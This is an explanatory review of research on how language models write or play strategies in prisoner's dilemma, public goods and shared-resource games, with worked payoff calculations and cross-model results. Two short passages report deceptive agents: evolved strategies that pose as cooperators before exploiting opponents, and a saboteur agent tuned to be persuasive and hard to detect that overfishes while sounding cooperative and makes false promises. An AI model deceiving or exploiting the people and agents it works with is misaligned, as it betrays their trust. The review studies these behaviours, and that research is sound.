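Having a cooperative partner is less of an advantage than before, and the defector now takes something from each tit-for-tat player it meets. The tipping point falls from above 99% to about 88%. In a Moran process with eight defectors and four tit-for-tat players, the chance that the defectors take over rises from about 20% to 54%.

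Qwen3-Max comes close to this example because its default aggressive strategies never cooperate. They took over in 19% of runs without noise, almost exactly as the calculation predicts, and in 77% with noise. The model wrote new strategies for the noisy game, so the increase also depends on how it responded to being told about noise, and it seems to have responded badly.

Forgiveness would prevent the endless retaliation, but it also helps exploiters. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can mask aggression. When moves always go as planned, a player who defects after a run of mutual cooperation must be trying to exploit its partner. With noise, the defection could be a mistake, so an exploiter who defects occasionally may go unpunished. The payoffs are consistent with this, but Willis and colleagues did not separately test whether strategies tolerate occasional defections.

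Claude 3.5 Sonnet's default cooperative strategies seem to forgive too little. Two of them earned 2.99 a round against each other without noise but only 2.07 with it, which is worse than plain tit for tat. The prose prompt raised the score with noise to 2.51. Willis and colleagues think the model may recognise accidents more easily in a realistic story than in an abstract game. The score for ChatGPT-4o's default strategies fell less with noise, from 3.00 to 2.62.

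In the 2025 study, the cooperative strategies still earned at least as much as the aggressive ones against every type of opponent under noise, but their lead was smaller. For ChatGPT-4o's self-refined strategies, the lead fell from 0.33 to 0.19 against aggressive opponents and from 0.42 to 0.14 against cooperative ones. When the lead is small, the outcome depends more on chance, which makes the attitude with more players at the start more likely to take over. With eight aggressive players at the start, the rate of aggressive takeovers accordingly rose from 49% to 63%, close to the 67% expected by chance.

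The same drift towards chance explains most of what Zúñiga Bolívar found in May. Across the twelve combinations, takeovers from eight aggressive players rose from 42% to 65% on average. From a balanced start, where chance would give 33%, they rose from 13% to 29%. The averages should have gone well past chance if noise had made aggression generally profitable, but they did not. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 77% with the prose prompt and 73% with self-refinement, and GLM-5.1 reached 80% with the prose prompt. These figures are too far above chance to put down to sampling error, so an aggressive majority probably did have a real advantage in those cases.

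Game theorists have known for decades how to deal with noise. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a generous tit for tat, which sometimes overlooks a defection, is very effective when the other players have not adapted to noise. When they have, a contrite version restores cooperation faster and without the risk of exploitation. A contrite player that has defected by accident accepts the retaliation and doesn't retaliate. A written strategy could easily do this by comparing the move it chose with the move the game recorded. The results above suggest that the models' strategies either seldom use such rules or use them poorly.

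### Why self-critique improved aggressive strategies

Willis and colleagues found that when ChatGPT-4o criticised and refined its own aggressive strategies, they earned more because they cooperated more. Their payoff rose from 1.81 to 2.20 against each other and from 2.09 to 2.57 against cooperative strategies. They also did much better against a set of standard strategies written by people. Refinement probably increased cooperation because the obvious flaw in a very aggressive strategy is that it gets stuck in mutual defection, and the obvious repair is to try cooperating again.

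The change is largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its aggressive strategies earn 1.00 against each other with the default prompt and 2.43 after self-refinement. With the default prompt, its cooperative strategies cooperate 56 percentage points more often than its aggressive ones. Self-refinement reduces this gap to 16 points.

Willis and colleagues nevertheless regard the improvement as potentially dangerous. If aggressive strategies earn nearly as much as cooperative ones, users have less reason to avoid them. Zúñiga Bolívar compares the two with an index that divides the average payoff of aggressive strategies by that of cooperative ones, weighting aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents equally. Self-refinement raised the index in all eight newer models, for example from 0.61 to 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When there was no noise, it also made takeovers that started with eight aggressive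 players more common in every one of these models.

ChatGPT-4o is the exception, as its takeovers fell from 66% to 49%. Self-refinement helped its cooperative strategies even more when they faced aggressive opponents. Their payoff rose from 1.55 to 2.53 a round, which is more than aggressive strategies earn against each other, so the tipping point disappeared. Willis and colleagues single out self-refined ChatGPT-4o as a significant risk when most players start out aggressive, but their own noiseless results suggest the opposite.

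Counting takeovers also exaggerates the harm, because a population of refined aggressive players does far better than a population of unrefined ones. In this game, welfare efficiency is the average payoff minus 1, divided by 2. An all-aggressive population scores 0.41 with ChatGPT-4o's default strategies and 0.60 with its refined ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the score rises from 0 to 0.72. If runs start with eight aggressive players and every run without a takeover ends in nearly full cooperation, the average final score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is about 0.87 with the default prompt and 0.83 with self-refinement, even though takeovers become almost five times as common. The same average for ChatGPT-4o rises from about 0.61 to 0.80.

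Refinement may not always make exploiters more cooperative. In *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, models repeatedly rewrote their strategies after analysing tournament results. Some of the new strategies were robustly cooperative, but others posed as cooperators, drew the opponent into cooperating and then exploited it. A model that only criticises its own plan has no tournament results to show which opponents can be tricked, so self-critique alone may be safer than refinement through competition.

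### Live play with an uncertain end

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested models in live play and told them only to maximise their own score. The payoffs were the same, but each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round. In the main tournaments, two models from Google and OpenAI joined ten classic strategies. Each agent started with two copies, and the more successful agents multiplied over five phases.

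Whether cooperation earns more than defection depends on how likely the game is to end after each round. If that chance is 25%, a player who always cooperates with tit for tat earns 12 points on average, and one who always defects against it earns 8. If the chance is 75%, the cooperator earns 4 and the defector earns 5.33. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 77% of its moves in the 25% tournament and 2% in the 75% tournament, where it grew from two copies to 16 of the 24 players. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves in the 75% tournament and had died out by the third phase.

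Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the exact numbers of survivors mean little. The change in Gemini's behavior is much more reliable because it appears across hundreds of matches. It also fits Zúñiga Bolívar's finding that Gemini 2.5 Flash writes some of the most successful aggressive strategies, although the two studies used very different prompts and ways of playing.

Gemini cooperated little in short matches, but it cooperated in 92.5% of its moves in another tournament, where each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. Its opponents there were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, random players and a program that estimates its opponent's strategy. A model told to look after itself can therefore cooperate when that benefits it, at least when it has one opponent at a time and can see exactly what that opponent did.

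## Public goods: how cooperation collapses below a threshold

The public goods game is the doubling project from the earlier examples, with *n* players who each receive one unit per round. If *C* of them contribute, the payoffs for the round are

contributor: 2*C*/*n*

defector: 1 + 2*C*/*n*

A defector therefore always earns 1 more than a contributor in the same round. A contributor that switched to defecting would gain 1 − 2/*n*, because it would keep its unit but lose the 2/*n* that the unit returns to it. This gain is 0.5 in a group of four, 0.8 in a group of ten and 0.99 in a group of 256.

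If exactly half the group contributes, each contributor gets back 1, the same as if nobody contributed. If fewer than half contribute, the contributors would be better off if nobody did. Half is therefore a reasonable point for a collective strategy to stop contributing, and the typical collective strategies of GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stop at about that point.

### The typical strategies

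For each model and attitude, Willis and colleagues print the strategy closest to the centre of its set in the May version. In outline, they work like this:

| Model | Collective | Selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Contributes first, and again whenever at least half its opponents did. Otherwise contributes with a chance of 70%, 40% or 25%, depending on how many did | Defects for two rounds. Then, if at least two opponents contributed, contributes with a chance slightly below the share of the group that did |
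| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Contributes first, and again if at least half the group's number did, not counting itself. After a bad round, defects once and then tries again with an even chance each round | Defects first. Once at least half the group has contributed, joins with a chance equal to that share, and stays while it earns at least 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Contributes first, and again if at least half the group did, counting itself | Defects for two rounds, then joins if at least half its opponents contributed in both and the number is not falling |

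All three selfish strategies defect in the last round. The collective strategies count contributors slightly differently, which can matter. In a group of ten, GPT's strategy needs five contributors including itself, while Gemini's needs five others, or six in total. GPT's always requires half the group, but Gemini's divides the group size by the multiplier, so its requirement would be a third of the group if the project tripled contributions.

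### A game with ten players

The earlier six-player example used GPT's pair of strategies. A group of ten shows more clearly how sudden the collapse is. With five collective copies and five selfish ones, the collective copies contribute in every round because five contributors are just enough. Each selfish copy sees five of its nine opponents contribute in the first two rounds, then contributes from the third round through the nineteenth. The group makes 185 of 200 possible contributions. With four collective copies, only four copies contribute in the first round, and none contribute after that.

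| Collective copies | Welfare efficiency | Each collective copy earns | Each selfish copy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 40.0 | – |
| 6 | 94% | 37.6 | 40.6 |
| 5 | 92.5% | 37.0 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 2% | 19.8 | 20.8 |
| 0 | 0% | – | 20.0 |

This illustration uses only two strategies and does not show the measured average. The groups in the sweep contain many strategies, some of which give up sooner or join more readily than these two.

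In this example, going from ten collective copies to five lowers the group's efficiency by only 7.5 points, but going from five to four lowers it by another 90.5. A developer who tested only a few compositions could easily miss the drop. The selfish copies cooperate when enough others have started, and their own earnings fall by almost half when cooperation collapses.

The collective copies could prevent the drop by contributing regardless of what the others do, but they would earn less. If the four collective copies contributed in all 20 rounds, the six selfish copies would never contribute, because each would see at most four of its nine opponents doing so. Efficiency would rise from 2% to 40%, but each collective copy would earn 16 instead of 19.8, while each selfish copy would earn 36 instead of 20.8. A model can therefore score well in groups with many exploiters either because its exploiters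 cooperate or because its collective strategies keep contributing when others don't.

An accidental defection does more harm early in the game. If one of five collective copies defects by accident in either of the first two rounds, the group falls to four contributors and never recovers. If the same accident happens in the middle of the game, the other collective copies still count nine contributors and keep contributing. The selfish copies react to the drop by defecting for two rounds and then contribute again, so the group loses 11 contributions in all.

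### When it pays to be the one who starts

Near the threshold, a selfish agent would earn more by acting as a collective one. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) analyses a repeated game between conditional cooperators and players who always defect. Adding one conditional cooperator keeps the others contributing only if the group is exactly one short of the number they require. If the group is further short, the added cooperator loses its first contribution and the others still stop. If the group already has enough, the others would have continued anyway, so it could have kept its contribution.

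Unlike constant defection, GPT's selfish strategy can be induced to cooperate. The table shows how much an agent in the ten-player game gains over 20 rounds by using GPT's collective strategy instead of the strategy the non-collective agents use.

| Other collective agents | If the rest always defect | If the rest use GPT's selfish strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Exactly 4 | −0.8 | +16.2 |
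| 5 or more | −16.0 | −2.4 |

Even an agent whose contribution brings the group to the threshold gains nothing against constant defectors, because five contributors only get their units back. The same agent gains 16.2 against GPT's selfish copies, because its contribution keeps the other four contributing until the rest join. An agent that contributes when the group doesn't need it also loses much less against the selfish copies, because they contribute in 17 of the 20 rounds themselves.

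An agent cannot know how many of its opponents are collective. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being collective. In a group of ten, exactly four of the other nine are collective about a quarter of the time, which lets the agent complete the threshold, and using the collective strategy gains it 2.6 on average. In a group of 256, the agent completes the threshold only 5% of the time, and using the collective strategy loses it 1.1 on average. A sensible selfish strategy might therefore start cooperation in a small group but wait for others in a large one. Exploiters who wait in a group of 256 may understand the game, although they all do worse if too many of them wait.

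Chance also matters less in large groups. If 40% of a population is collective and groups form at random, 37% of groups of ten have the five collective members that GPT's pair needs. Fewer than one in a thousand groups of 256 have the required 128. At 60% collective, 83% of groups of ten and more than 99.9% of groups of 256 have enough. Under such a rule, a population below the threshold still has some successful groups if they are small, but almost none if they are large.

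### The measured results

In the February sweep, DeepSeek R1's groups did well even when they contained only exploitative strategies. Claude Haiku 4.5's groups fell to the minimum as exploitative strategies replaced collective ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's and GPT-5 Mini's groups needed a majority of collective strategies to do well.

DeepSeek's result suggests that strategies written for individual gain can sustain cooperation without any collective strategies to start it. This is surprising because DeepSeek is a reasoning model, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that such models often free-ride in live play. But DeepSeek was the model most sensitive to the rewording of the February prompt, and it may have just followed the stray "collective" instruction, if the exploitative prompt contained it. Even if the result holds, it applies only to groups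 made up entirely of DeepSeek strategies. When the models competed in this game, Claude's exploitative strategies won every imitation run.

In May, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's groups did not collapse at any mix of strategies, even when all were selfish. The groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini collapsed when about 40% of their strategies were collective. Both models therefore meet the minimum standard of doing well with a collective majority, but ideally their groups would decline gradually instead of collapsing.

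Gemini's selfish strategies are far more likely than the other models' to contribute in the first round, which Willis and colleagues suggest is a key reason for its robustness. Its collective strategies don't explain its success, since they cooperated much less than the other models' in the fingerprint games.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let *f* be the collective share of a group and *q* the share of selfish strategies that contribute in the opening rounds. If everyone continues or joins when half the group contributes, cooperation survives if

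*f* + *q*(1 − *f*) ≥ 1/2

If no selfish strategies open by contributing (*q* = 0), the group needs 50% collective strategies to sustain cooperation, as in the ten-player example. That share falls to 40% if one in six selfish strategies opens by contributing, and to zero if half do. Gemini's results at every composition are what one would expect if many of its selfish strategies open by contributing and continue as long as others do.

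The same calculation suggests two possible reasons why GPT's groups collapsed nearer 40% than 50%. A few of its selfish strategies may start by contributing, although the typical one does not, and these early contributions can lead everyone to contribute. Alternatively, some of its collective strategies may tolerate more defectors. That alone doesn't help if the selfish strategies still wait for half the group to contribute. At 45% collective, for example, the tolerant strategies could go on contributing while the selfish ones never joined. The contributors would then earn 0.9 a round, less than if they all stopped.

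The typical strategies predict the measured results less well for the other two models. Gemini's typical selfish strategy opens with a defection, so groups made of copies of its typical pair would usually need a collective majority to cooperate, but the measured groups did not. The reverse holds for Claude, whose typical pair would cooperate more than the measured groups did. In a large group, Claude's typical selfish strategy contributes at nearly the same rate as the group did in the previous round, and its typical collective strategy contributes at a higher rate unless everyone is already contributing, so contributions would rise from almost any starting point. In a group of 256 with 30% collective copies, contributions would fall to about 20% in the second round, pass 50% around the sixth and approach 100% towards the end, except in the last round. Efficiency would be roughly 70%.

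Claude's actual groups collapsed, so many of its other selfish strategies must contribute less readily than the typical one. Willis and colleagues chose the typical strategies by their behavior in the four-player fingerprint games, which may explain the difference. In those games, with three opponents, the probability that Claude's typical selfish strategy contributes never exceeds 50%, so it looks much like a strategy that hardly ever contributes. The two behave very differently in a group of 256. Reading one typical strategy is therefore a poor substitute for running the whole set at the group size being studied.

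### A multiplier of 3

Willis and colleagues repeated the February sweep with a project that triples contributions instead of doubling them. The curves were very similar, and the researchers conclude that the models' behavior is not sensitive to the multiplier.

The check provides limited evidence about incentives because welfare efficiency here counts only contributions. If every strategy ignored the multiplier, the two curves would be identical apart from random variation. Their similarity therefore shows that the strategies make little use of the multiplier, even though it changes what they should do. With a multiplier of 3, contributors get their units back if a third of the group contributes, so a collective strategy that still gives up when fewer than half contribute abandons some projects from which it would have profited.

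In a group of ten with four of GPT's typical collective copies, each contributor would get 1.2 back in the first round, more than the 1 it would have if nobody contributed. GPT's copies would still stop contributing, while Gemini's typical collective copies would continue because each needs only three others to contribute. The February check did not include these May models, so it does not show whether Gemini's groups would do better with a higher multiplier.

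### Models that choose every round

Live play gives a different result on the multiplier. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a public goods game with three players and ten rounds. The players knew the length of the game and saw everyone's past choices. In each round, they could contribute 10 to a pool that the game multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided equally. The prompt included worked examples with the actual payoffs:

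| Multiplier | Result of contributing alone | Each player's gain if all contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −6.33 | 1 |
| 2.0 | −3.33 | 10 |
| 2.9 | −0.33 | 19 |

Cooperation generally rose with the multiplier for all three models. One likely reason the written strategies behaved differently is that the live players received actual numbers, while the models that wrote strategies received only a symbol. It may be easier for a model to respond to "you will lose 0.33" than to write a rule that works well for every possible value. The two studies also used different models and group sizes, so comparing them cannot establish this explanation.

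Raising the multiplier did little to make players contribute when they were told to be selfish. Across the three multipliers, GPT-4o never contributed, Mistral Large contributed about 1% of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 2%. Even if all of Claude's contributions came at 2.9, and each multiplier counted equally, its rate there would be only about 6%. Yet at 2.9, a player risks a third of a point by contributing, and three players who all contribute gain 19 each. The selfish players quickly settled on not contributing and almost never tested whether the others would respond to a contribution.

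Huynh and colleagues interpret Claude's 2% as a cooperative tendency that persists under selfish instructions. Each model's averages come from six to ten runs, so such a small difference is weak evidence. The evidence for the failure to explore is much stronger. That failure resembles what happens in all-selfish groups using GPT's typical strategy, where every copy would join a majority but none starts one.

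Cooperation also declined over the ten rounds, from about 40–60% at the start. Players told to be cooperative stayed divided for longer, with some still contributing late in the game while others defected. The prompt told even these players to maximise their own payoff, so "cooperative" here is weaker than the collective attitude in the written strategies. Cooperative players contributed up to 29 percentage points more when prompted in English than in Vietnamese. Willis and colleagues print only English prompts, and the threshold might be different for assistants instructed in other languages.

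The study does not report results for each mix of selfish and cooperative players, so it cannot be used to locate a threshold. There are also few points where a threshold could fall, because a mixed group of three has either one or two selfish players.

Some models in live play hardly react to the course of the game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran ten-round games with four players, all Qwen 2.5 models. Each token contributed returned 0.4 to every player, a multiplier of 1.6. Human contributions in the same game fell over time, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models did not defect more in the last round, even when told it was the last. Teo concludes that they choose a level of cooperation that suits the type of game and do not update it as they learn about the other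 players. Such players would be less likely to start a collapse, but they would also give a free rider little reason to change. Teo's players had no selfish instructions beyond a competitive framing in some games, so the results are weak evidence about groups with many exploiters.

Larger groups of other models do show a decline, and a few reliable contributors can stop it. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues had groups of ten agents play a game that tripled contributions. All the agents in a group used the same model, either GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Without intervention, contributions started at about 55% of each player's wealth and typically fell, at an estimated rate of roughly 3 percentage points a round. Replacing one player with a program that always contributed everything almost stopped the decline. With two such programs, the other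 players' contributions rose by about 1 percentage point a round.

Two unconditional contributors would not get eight copies of GPT-5.4 Mini's typical selfish strategy to cooperate, because two out of nine opponents is far below half. They would bring about cooperation in a group with three copies of the model's collective strategy and five selfish ones, which is two short of the threshold. The live players in Hu and colleagues' experiment seem to respond more gradually. One full contributor raises the average that the others see by only about 5 points in the first round, yet it noticeably changes the trend. But none of these players were told to exploit the group, which probably made them easier to influence.

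When their group included unconditional contributors, the live players also took some advantage of the help by giving less relative to what they expected from others, though total contributions held up. In a final one-round game with nine strangers, players from those groups were not significantly more generous than players from the other groups.

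## A shared resource: early exploitation that cannot be undone

In the public goods game, a group that stops contributing can start again in any later round and loses only the gains from the rounds in between. The common-pool game adds a shared stock, like a forest or a fishery, so what agents take in one round is missing in the next. The outcome therefore depends on when agents exploit the group as well as on how many do.

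### Harvest and regrowth

The stock begins at its carrying capacity, the most that the environment can hold, which is 4 units per player. In each round of the game that Willis and colleagues use, a cooperator takes 1/(2*n*) of the current stock and a defector takes 1/*n*. At full stock, that is 2 units for a cooperator and 4 for a defector. If a share *c* of the group cooperates, the harvest leaves *c*/2 of the stock. With *R* for what is left and *k* for the capacity, the next round starts with

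*R* + 2*R*(1 − *R*/*k*)

If everyone cooperates when the stock is full, half of it is left and regrows to exactly full, so each player can take 2 units in every round. If everyone defects, nothing is left to regrow. The equations imply that one round of universal defection empties the stock at any level. Over 20 rounds, each player ends with 40 units if everyone always cooperates and 4 if everyone always defects.

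A single cooperator prevents total loss, but this helps a small group much more than a large one. If only one of four players cooperates in the first round, the stock regrows to 34% of capacity, and two rounds of full cooperation bring it back above half. With only one cooperator among 64 players, the stock regrows to just 2%, and getting back above half takes nine rounds of full cooperation.

### How many exploiters a stock can bear

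Willis and colleagues do not calculate how many constant exploiters the stock can support, but the answer follows from their equations. Let *s* be the stock as a fraction of capacity. If the same share *c* restrains itself in every round, the next round's stock is

1.5*cs* − 0.5*c*²*s*²

The stock settles where this equals *s*. Dividing both sides by *s* gives 1 = 1.5*c* − 0.5*c*²*s*, and therefore

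*s* = (3*c* − 2) / *c*²

This is positive only if *c* is greater than two thirds. When the stock is small, it is multiplied by about 1.5*c* each round, so with a smaller share of restrained agents it shrinks towards zero. The equations also give the payoffs over 20 rounds:

| Share that restrains itself | Stock settles at | Each restrained agent earns | Each exploiter earns | Welfare efficiency |
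|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 40.0 | – | 95% |
| 90% | 86% | 35.3 | 70.6 | 92% |
| 75% | 44% | 23.1 | 46.1 | 65% |
| 50% | 0% | 6.2 | 12.5 | 14% |

Exploiters always earn twice as much as restrained agents, so they would not notice a problem by comparing their earnings with their neighbours'. But when exploiters make up half the group, each earns less than a third of what it would have earned if all the agents had been restrained. By the eleventh round, the stock is down to 3% of capacity.

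Group size also changes the incentive, because a selfish agent has some reason to hold back in a small group but almost none in a large one. A lone exploiter in a group of four earns 46 units, only 6 more than if it had cooperated. From the 13th round on, it takes less than the 2 units per round that a full stock would have given it. A lone exploiter in a group of 64 earns about 79 units, because its harvest barely affects the stock.

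Exploiters that change course have to do so early. Suppose half the group always restrains itself, while the other half takes the larger share for a while and then restrains itself too. The exploiters end with 40.0 units each if they switch after one round, the same as if they had cooperated throughout. They end with 38.7 if they switch after two rounds, 31.6 after five and 17.1 after ten. These figures assume they all switch together. An exploiter that switches alone in a large group halves its own harvest and hardly helps the stock, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

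### What the written strategies did

In the February sweep, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model whose groups reached the maximum at every size, and they did so only when every strategy was collective. Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini scored close to the worst possible outcome unless most strategies were collective. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did better than those three when few strategies were collective. Mistral's result is weak evidence about its exploiters, because its exploitative and collective strategies were nearly the same. Every model did worse as groups grew.

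In May, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the best result with groups of four, which did well whatever the mix of selfish and collective strategies, even when all four were selfish. It also had the worst result, with groups of 64, which reached an efficiency of only 50% even with no selfish strategies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini reached high efficiency at every group size when all strategies were collective, but when most were selfish, larger groups did worse.

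An efficiency of 50% is what a group would score if about 70% of its members restrained themselves in every round. It could also be an average over some groups that kept their stock and others that lost it early. Either way, many of Gemini's collective strategies must have taken the larger share, although their prompt asked them to serve the group. This agrees with the behavioural fingerprints, in which the strategies cooperated at these rates in the common-pool game:

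| Model | Collective | Selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 33% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues do not explain why Gemini's strategies work in a group of four and fail in a group of 64. One possible reason is that many of them show restraint only if all or nearly all opponents do, a condition that three opponents can often meet but 63 seldom will. On average, Gemini's collective strategies for the public goods game most resemble a rule that cooperates only if all three opponents did. The anomaly with the word "collective", which produced fairly selfish strategies in this game, cannot be the whole explanation, because it also affected the other two models.

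In the fingerprint games, Claude's selfish strategies took heavily at first but showed more restraint in later rounds, eventually cooperating more than Claude's collective strategies. Willis and colleagues think the selfish strategies were probably responding to the stock they had run down. That restraint is sensible for a selfish agent, but it comes too late to avoid most of the loss, which the earlier calculation shows comes from the first few rounds. Claude's groups with a selfish majority still did badly when they were large.

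### Rules that watch the stock

Willis and colleagues read a selection of the strategies and found that most seemed to decide based on the level of the stock, not on what opponents did. This is an advantage for a collective agent, because a threshold rule that counts cooperators punishes free riders by defecting, which here means taking more. If every agent retaliates in the same round, the resource is gone for good.

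Exploiters that hold back when the stock is low also undo some of the damage they cause. Suppose half the group always cooperates, and the other half takes the larger share only while the stock is at least half full. After the opening rounds, the stock moves between about 36% and 62% of capacity. Compared with a group whose exploiters always take the larger share, each exploiter ends with 31 units instead of 12.5, each cooperator ends with 20 instead of 6, and efficiency is 57% instead of 14%.

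But a rule that looks reasonable in a mixed group can destroy the resource if everyone uses it. The game starts at full stock, so every copy of this rule takes the larger share in the first round and leaves nothing for the second.

A rule based on the stock also does not punish free riders. If one agent takes too much, the stock falls and the agents with this rule restrain themselves more, which makes up for part of the damage and leaves more for the free rider. A rule that counts cooperators can at least penalize exploitation. The stock also falls only after agents have taken too much, so it gives no warning at the start, when restraint matters most.

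### Live play on a shared lake

Studies of live play have mostly used a simpler lake. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the agents can each take 10 tons a month from a full lake without depleting it. The lake is lost if the stock falls below 5 tons. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

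Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models with instructions that favored neither greed nor cooperation, and most lost the resource quickly. GPT-4o did best, keeping it for 12 months in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%. Smaller models such as Llama-3-8B never got past the first month. These groups had no exploiters, so their failures show that agents can ruin a resource without being told to be selfish.

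Later replications narrowed the gap between large and small models. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishing scenario three times per model. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newly added DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months, while GPT-4o mini and the other small models collapsed within two months. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a recent model with only 14 billion parameters, could sustain the resource. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also found that models trained to reason did better than general models of similar size.

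A small change in the prompt can make a failing group succeed. Piatti and colleagues prompted some agents to consider what would happen if everyone took more than a stated amount, an idea from moral philosophy called universalization. In the replication by Curvo and colleagues, groups of GPT-4o mini agents given this prompt lasted 12 months instead of one. Silverio and colleagues found that most of the benefit comes from the number in the prompt, not from the moral principle. The weaker agents apparently needed to know how much they could safely take. The models that wrote strategies did not depend on this hint because their prompt gave the rules of the game, so the strategies' failures are harder to attribute to poor arithmetic.

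Newer models do not manage the lake reliably either. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a version in which each of five agents needs 7 units a round to survive. A full lake can supply 50 units a round, more than the 35 they need. Even so, when agents could talk but not pass laws, at least one agent survived all 12 rounds in 72.5% of the 40 runs, and only 52.5% of runs had no starvation. In another condition, the lake's capacity gradually fell to 65, so the supply over the whole game was just enough if the agents saved some of the early surplus. Only 20% of those runs lasted to the end, and only 5% did so without starvation.

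### Adding greedy agents

Piatti and colleagues also tested how one exploiter affects a functioning group. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a sustainable norm. A fifth then joined, knowing nothing of those months and aiming to maximise its own profit without concern for the others. The survival rate was 33%, compared with 53% in the ordinary groups, and the average catch per agent over the whole run was 35 tons, compared with 66. With five runs in each of three scenarios, this means five of 15 runs survived instead of eight, a difference that could easily be chance. The drop in the catch is clearer. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then reduced it after the others talked to it.

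Curvo and colleagues varied the number of overfishing agents by mixing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o mini. The prompt did not tell GPT-4o mini to be selfish, but when all the agents in a group ran on it, each took 20 tons in the first month, which emptied the lake.

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o mini agents | Runs lasting 12 months | Average months | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 12.0 | 80% |
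| 3 | 2 | 30% | 6.3 | 36% |
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 1.0 | 20% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 1.3 | 20% |

The GPT-4o mini agents began to fish more sustainably after the first conversation, but by then it was often too late. If three of them take 20 tons each and two DeepSeek agents take 10 tons each, only 20 tons are left, and the second month starts with 40. Each agent would then have to take no more than 4 tons to stop the decline. How long a group lasts depends on which models the other agents use as well as on how many agents overfish, since four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average. The drop between one and two overfishing agents resembles the two-thirds threshold in the written game, but this is probably a coincidence because the lakes regrow differently and the catches differ in size.

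A deliberate saboteur does more damage. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) put one uncooperative agent in a group of four. A separate procedure wrote that agent's plan, scored it for profit, persuasiveness and how hard it would be to detect, and revised it every turn. Groups of GPT-5-mini lasted 12 months without this agent but only 6.0 on average with it, and groups of GPT-4.1-mini lasted 5.2 with it. Groups collapsed fastest when the agent took more than its fair share, often while sounding cooperative, or moved first to set the terms. They lasted longer when it made false promises, and it did the least harm when it acted only to punish overfishing.

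Only the two GPT models produced perfectly stable cooperative groups, although Kulshreshtha and colleagues describe cooperative groups in general that way. Without an exploiter, groups of Llama 3.3 70B agents lasted 12 months in a fifth of their runs, and groups of Mistral 7B agents never did. In groups like these, an exploiter speeds up a collapse that would probably have happened anyway.

Differences in the rules explain part of the contrast with the written strategies. In Willis and colleagues' game, one constant exploiter in a group of four can take only a quarter of the stock each round, and if the others hold back, the stock settles at 44%. In GovSim, one agent can ask for the whole lake, so the others' restraint does not guarantee that anything will be left. The group needs to persuade such an agent or restrain it in some other way.

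Unequal power also makes exploitation harder to contain. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents with equal power kept a shared pool near capacity over 12 rounds. The more unequal the agents' power was, the earlier and more often the pool collapsed.

### When agents do not know the payoffs

In all of these games, the agents are told how the resource works. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) removed this information in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, partly because a model may have learned the standard answer to a familiar game in training. Each agent chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1, and its catch depends on that effort and on the stock. The prompt omits the formulas for the catch and for regrowth. According to their 2025 preprint, the prompt includes how much the agent must eat each day, that the agent dies if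 its payoff becomes negative, and what its personal strategy and the community's policy are. The agent also sees what others did and earned. It can give up some of its payoff to punish another agent, learn from successful agents, and propose and vote on a rule for the group.

The researchers gave each agent an initial belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for altruists or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant" for selfish agents. For each of seven models, they compared all-selfish, half-and-half and all-altruistic groups, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds per condition. A run ended early if the stock collapsed or an agent starved.

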